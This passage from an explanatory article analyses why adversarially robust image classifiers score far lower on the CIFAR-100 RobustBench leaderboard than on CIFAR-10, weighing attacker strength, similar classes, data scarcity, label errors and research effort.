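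The reported gains on CIFAR-100 are 0.4 points for the record network, from 42.7%, and 0.8 points for Cui's, from 38.6%. The modified networks use the same synthetic images as the originals, so extra data doesn't prevent a comparison. The evaluation is a bigger problem because it doesn't follow the leaderboard's procedure. The new layer switches abruptly between options, which makes its gradients misleading, so Wang attacked two smoother substitutes, tested the resulting images on the real model, and added Square Attack. This approach is sensible, but images made against a substitute can fail where a direct attack would succeed.

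Two further differences make the 43.1% hard to place in the ranking. The prediction for one image can depend on the other images in its batch, which the board's definition of robust accuracy does not allow for. The unmodified record network also has 73.6% clean accuracy in Wang's table but 75.22% on the board, and different attacks cannot explain that gap. The 0.4-point gain is about 40 images, and MeanSparse's larger gain on this board disappeared after an adaptive attack, so the result is not good evidence of a new record.

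### Was progress slower than on CIFAR-10?

Bunzel concluded that progress on CIFAR-100 "has been much slower". His year-by-year figures cover only ImageNet and CIFAR-10 under L-infinity changes, so they cannot be used to test this claim. The table below makes a direct comparison using the scores that Croce and colleagues list. It adds the CIFAR-10 L-infinity board, where the attacker has the same limit as on CIFAR-100 and the models come from the same three papers. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy.

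| Board | Robust accuracy, 2019 (%) | Robust accuracy, 2023 (%) | Gain (points) | Fall in robust error | Gain from Gowal to Wang (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 L2 | 69.24 | 84.97 | 15.73 | 51% | 4.44 |
| CIFAR-10 L-infinity | 54.92 | 70.69 | 15.77 | 35% | 4.82 |
| CIFAR-100 L-infinity | 28.42 | 42.66 | 14.24 | 20% | 5.78 |

CIFAR-100 accuracy rose only a little more slowly than L2 accuracy, by 3.5 points a year over 49 months compared with 4.6 points a year over 41 months. Between October 2020 and February 2023, when the same two groups set the starting and ending scores, CIFAR-100 gained the most points of the three leaderboards.

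The fall in robust error supports Bunzel. The L2 record holder makes half as many errors under attack as its 2019 predecessor, and the CIFAR-100 record holder makes four fifths as many. However, this measure favours leaderboards that started with high robust accuracy, because the same gain in points removes a larger share of a small error. CIFAR-100 improved more in the number of images classified correctly under attack, which grew by half there and by less than a quarter on the L2 leaderboard.

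Progress on CIFAR-100 is therefore fairly called "much slower" if judged by how much of the problem remains, but not if judged by points gained. The whole fall in robust error on CIFAR-100 came from fewer mistakes on clean images, since attack loss did not shrink, whereas on the L2 board 11.02 of the 15.73 points came from a smaller attack loss.

Neither record has changed since 2023, but Bartoldson and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 L-infinity record to 73.71% in 2024 with a larger network, a WideResNet-94-16. The CIFAR-100 leaderboard has no model from their paper, so it doesn't show whether the same approach would raise the record there.

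## Why CIFAR-100 robust accuracy is so much lower

The CIFAR-100 record is about half the CIFAR-10 L2 record, partly because of the dataset and partly because of the stronger attacker. The CIFAR-10 L-infinity board helps separate these two effects because it has the same images as the L2 board and the same attacker as the CIFAR-100 board.

### One network on three boards

Wang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 for each of the three boards. This model suits the comparison better than their larger record network because Bunzel reports the accuracy of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on both datasets. Clean cost and clean loss mean the same thing. The last two columns and the split below them come from subtracting published scores and are not themselves published results.

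| Board | Ordinary model, clean (%) | Robust model, clean (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean cost (points) | Attack loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 L2 | 96.00 | 95.16 | 83.68 | 0.84 | 11.48 |
| CIFAR-10 L-infinity | 96.00 | 92.44 | 67.31 | 3.56 | 25.13 |
| CIFAR-100 L-infinity | 80.75 | 72.58 | 38.77 | 8.17 | 33.81 |

Robust accuracy is 44.9 points lower in the last row than in the first. The stronger attacker accounts for 16.4 of these points, mostly because models lose more accuracy under attack. The other 28.5 points come from the change of dataset. Ordinary models are 15.3 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, the larger loss of clean accuracy from robust training adds 4.6, and the larger loss under attack adds 8.7.

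The CIFAR-10 L-infinity model was trained on 20 million synthetic images for 2,400 epochs, and the other two networks on 50 million for 1,600. Wang and colleagues also report an L-infinity run with 50 million images and 1,600 epochs. It reached 67.17%, so the difference in training shifts the split between attacker and dataset by only 0.14 points. Their larger WideResNet-70-16 was trained on 50 million images for 2,000 epochs in all three settings. With that network, the change of attacker accounts for 14.3 points of the gap and the change of dataset for 28.0.

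The split shows where the points are lost, but it doesn't identify causes. The split also depends on the baseline. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that Croce and colleagues list scores 94.78% on CIFAR-10, not 96.00%. Against that baseline, the robust L2 network is 0.38 points more accurate on clean images, which is possible because it had 50 million synthetic images and the ordinary network had none. Taking the steps in a different order could also give different numbers. RobustBench has no CIFAR-100 leaderboard for L2 changes, so nobody can check whether the stronger attacker lowers accuracy by 16 points there too.

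Counting in percentage points also understates the effect of the attack on CIFAR-100, because an attack can only lower accuracy on images the network would otherwise classify correctly. On CIFAR-10, 73% of the network's correct answers survive the L-infinity attack, compared with 53% on CIFAR-100. Moving to CIFAR-100 multiplies the accuracy of ordinary models by 0.84, the share of that accuracy that remains after robust training by 0.93, and the share of correct answers that survive the attack by 0.73. The attack is therefore the largest part of the dataset's effect in relative terms, whereas the difference between ordinary models is the largest part in points.

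### Clean cost across the boards

Wang's networks have unusually low clean costs. Bunzel compared all 186 robust models on four RobustBench boards with several kinds of ordinary model. Some of his references come from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. Others are ordinary models with the same architecture as the robust one, which come closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. Where he found no published accuracy for an architecture, he used a related one as a stand-in. The average clean costs, in points, are:

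| Ordinary model used for comparison | CIFAR-10 L2 | CIFAR-10 L-infinity | CIFAR-100 L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on Papers with Code | 7.71 | 12.01 | 29.47 |
| Median on Papers with Code | 7.11 | 11.41 | 24.34 |
| Same architecture or a stand-in | 3.50 | 7.59 | 17.47 |
| Same architecture only | 4.04 | 7.92 | 13.96 |

The 17.47-point average is probably too high, because Bunzel appears to have compared some CIFAR-100 models with a CIFAR-10 baseline. He puts the MeanSparse model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, 20.21 points below its stand-in baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, the figure he gives for a WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. The largest architecture-matched drop he reports for CIFAR-100, 34.48 points, is also exactly 95.34 minus the 60.86% of Gowal's network without extra data. Six entries on the board are plain WideResNet-70-16 networks or MeanSparse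 versions of them. If he used this baseline for all six, replacing it with the 80.75% of the smaller WideResNet-28-10 would lower the average to about 15.2 points.

The 13.96 in the last row appears correct. None of the ten models it averages is a WideResNet-70-16, and recalculating the average from the leaderboard's clean accuracies gives the same figure. Robust models therefore lose about three and a half times as much clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 as on the CIFAR-10 L2 leaderboard, though the averages cover only ten and nine models, respectively.

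Much of that drop was avoidable. Among CIFAR-100 entries using a WideResNet-28-10, it was 21.52 points for Hendrycks's model (2019), 18.34 for Rebuffi's (2021), 8.17 for Wang's (2023) and 6.90 for Cui's (2024). The network and the attacker's limit stayed the same, so the improvement came from data and training.

### Similar classes

Scores may be lower on CIFAR-100 because many of its classes look alike, such as oak and pine, and a small change is enough to turn one into the other. The dataset's 20 broader groups, with five classes each, can be used to test this. In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) ran a 20-step PGD attack under the same perturbation limit as the CIFAR-100 leaderboard and counted how many wrong answers still fell in the right group.

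When an adversarially trained network misclassified images under attack, 39.06% of its wrong answers were in the same group as the correct class. A wrong class picked at random would be in that group only about 4% of the time, because the group contains four of the 99 wrong classes. Similar classes therefore account for far more than their share of the errors. If the 39.06% also held for Wang's WideResNet-28-10, counting any answer from the right group as correct would raise its robust accuracy from 38.77% to about 63%, not far below the 67.31% it reaches on CIFAR-10.

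That estimate is generous because the attack was designed only to cause a wrong answer, not specifically one from another group. Ma and colleagues also built an attack that targets every class outside the correct group in turn, which they consider a more accurate test of group-level robustness.

Many of the 61% of errors that leave the group are probably also confusions between classes that look alike, because the groups follow meaning more than appearance. Dolphins belong to the aquatic mammals and sharks to the fish, for example, although the two look alike in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

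On clean images, 35.57% of errors were within the group, nearly as high a share as under attack. Similar classes therefore make CIFAR-100 harder with or without an attacker, which fits the large difference in ordinary models' accuracy on the two datasets.

CIFAR-10 provides a second test, because all its classes have the same number of training images. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) measured robust accuracy for each class. With standard adversarial training and a PGD attack, it ranged from 25.3% for cats to 71.6% for automobiles. The six animal classes averaged 42.8% and the four vehicle classes 66.3%. The network most often confused cats and dogs, and it rarely confused an animal with a vehicle.

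Neither the number of images nor the attacker can explain this difference of more than 23 points. Similarity between classes may not explain all of it either, since animals also vary more in pose. Tian and colleagues found that changing the image backgrounds was enough to improve the weakest class. On CIFAR-100, they saw the same tendency to confuse similar classes, and large differences in robustness between classes.

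*Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) adds some evidence from a certified network that could answer with a set of up to five classes. For 78% of the CIFAR-100 images with a certified answer, all the classes in the set belonged to one group, even though training did not use the groups. A set with only one class always meets this condition, so the figure may overstate the pattern.

### Fewer images per class

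The tenfold difference in training images per class could matter more for robust models than for ordinary ones. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* cites work arguing that robust training needs far larger datasets than standard training. Wang and colleagues write that many researchers attribute robust overfitting to a shortage of data, though others dispute this.

Their CIFAR-10 tests support that explanation. The 9.08-point drop in robust accuracy between the best epoch and the last shrank to 6.86 points with 50,000 synthetic images, 5.43 with 100,000 and 0.80 with 200,000, and it vanished with 500,000.

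If a shortage of images were the main reason for the low CIFAR-100 scores, adding images should narrow the gap between the two datasets' scores. The table compares models trained with the same kind of extra data on both datasets, under the same L-infinity limit. All are WideResNet-70-16 networks except the last, which is Debenedetti's largest vision transformer.

| Extra data | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Gap (points) | CIFAR-100 score as a share of CIFAR-10 score |
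|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gowal and colleagues) | 57.14 | 30.03 | 27.11 | 53% |
| Real photographs (Gowal and colleagues) | 65.87 | 36.88 | 28.99 | 56% |
| 1 million DDPM images (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 64.20 | 34.64 | 29.56 | 54% |
| 1 million EDM images (Wang and colleagues) | 65.54 | 38.69 | 26.85 | 59% |
| 50 million EDM images (Wang and colleagues) | 70.69 | 42.66 | 28.03 | 60% |
| ImageNet pre-training (Debenedetti and colleagues) | 57.58 | 35.08 | 22.50 | 61% |

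For the WideResNets, extra data raised both scores by similar amounts and left a gap of 27 to 30 points. The CIFAR-100 score rose from 53% to 60% of the CIFAR-10 score. The number of synthetic images per class can explain little of the remaining gap. Fifty million images give each CIFAR-100 class as many as five million give each CIFAR-10 class, and increasing the number from five to 50 million on CIFAR-10 added only 0.48 points when training length stayed the same.

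However, synthetic images are not a full substitute for real ones. The diffusion model for CIFAR-100 was also trained on only 500 images per class, so it can't be expected to generate kinds of oak tree absent from those images. Its FID of 2.09 is nearly as good as the 1.82 on CIFAR-10, but FID compares generated images with the training images, so it can't detect variety missing from the training set.

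Real images from outside the dataset are a better test, but the results with them are mixed. Gowal's added photographs did not narrow the gap in points. The transformer, which was pre-trained on ImageNet, has the smallest gap in the table. However, it also does much worse on CIFAR-10 than the WideResNets trained with extra data, so its small gap may reflect the architecture or the training recipe. Hendrycks's convolutional network was also pre-trained on ImageNet, and its gap is 26.50 points.

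Outside data has a much clearer effect on ordinary models. The ordinary ResNet-152 in MixedNUTS, which had such data, is more than ten points more accurate on CIFAR-100 than the ordinary WideResNet-28-10. More training data or larger networks would therefore remove a good part of the 15.3-point difference between ordinary models.

A direct test would be to train robust CIFAR-10 models on only 500 images per class. Wang's experiments measure the gain from adding images to the full 5,000 per class, so they don't show how much robust accuracy would fall if that number were cut tenfold.

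### Wrong labels

Labelling errors can explain only a small part of the difference in clean accuracy. They are plausible in a dataset with 100 classes and tiny images, and a classifier that correctly recognises a mislabelled image is marked wrong. But the best ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier in Bunzel's comparison scores 96.08%, so labels that no classifier can match lower accuracy by at most 3.92 percentage points.

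The share of wrong labels could be higher than that, because a classifier can learn to repeat mistakes that are common in the training set. An attack may also change these mistaken predictions easily, since the image shows something else, so wrong labels could lower robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. Even so, they could explain most of the 28.5-point gap only if they affected a far larger share of the test set than the clean scores suggest.

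### A ceiling below 100%

Some images may be impossible to classify robustly. Suppose a picture of an oak and a picture of a maple differ by at most 16/255 in every pixel value. The image halfway between them is then within 8/255 of both, and no classifier can label it both "oak" and "maple". An attack can also change a picture so much that people would no longer recognise its original class.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated such a ceiling for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity changes of 8/255. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict a network's loss. For perfect synthetic images, the formula is

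$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. Converted into accuracy, it implies a limit of about 90%.

This extrapolates far beyond their best network's accuracy of 73.71%. To check the prediction, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that this network misclassified. If people would have recognised all the others, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. On the same assumption, GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, would score 85.31%.

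Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. An image counted as valid if one person recognised it with high confidence or at least two of the four judges, including GPT-4, classified it correctly. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the human average would be 96.46%.

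The agreement between the two estimates is suggestive, but three researchers from the same team are a small sample. The attack also targeted the network, not the people, so 90.46% does not measure human robustness.

The ceiling is probably lower on CIFAR-100, because an attacker needs smaller changes to make one class look like another when the classes are as similar as oak and maple. But it would have to be much lower to explain the whole 28.5-point gap. Invalid images make up 7.3% of the CIFAR-10 test set, and they would have to make up about 36% of the CIFAR-100 test set. Bartoldson and colleagues did not test CIFAR-100, and they call for studies of invalid images on other benchmarks.

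### Less effort on CIFAR-100

Researchers have put more work into CIFAR-10 under L-infinity perturbations than into CIFAR-100. Bunzel counted 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and 38 on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard. Wang and colleagues tested batch size, label smoothing and the TRADES constant $\beta$ on CIFAR-10, then used the same $\beta$ for CIFAR-100. Varying $\beta$ from 2 to 8 changed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one point, so tuning it separately for CIFAR-100 might bring a modest gain.

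The RobustBench CIFAR-100 leaderboard also has no entry comparable to the largest scaling effort on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson's record model used 300 million synthetic images, six times as many as Wang's. His team found that Wang's network was too large for its training budget. With the same budget, a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights reached 71.59% on CIFAR-10, about a percentage point more than Wang's network with 267 million.

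The same approach might well raise the CIFAR-100 record, but the full gain on CIFAR-10 was only 3.02 points, and an equal gain would bring CIFAR-100 to about 45.7%. Unequal effort also can't explain why CIFAR-100 scores are half those on the L2 board, because Wang's two record models had the same architecture, number of synthetic images and number of epochs, and the L2 board has fewer entries than the CIFAR-100 board.
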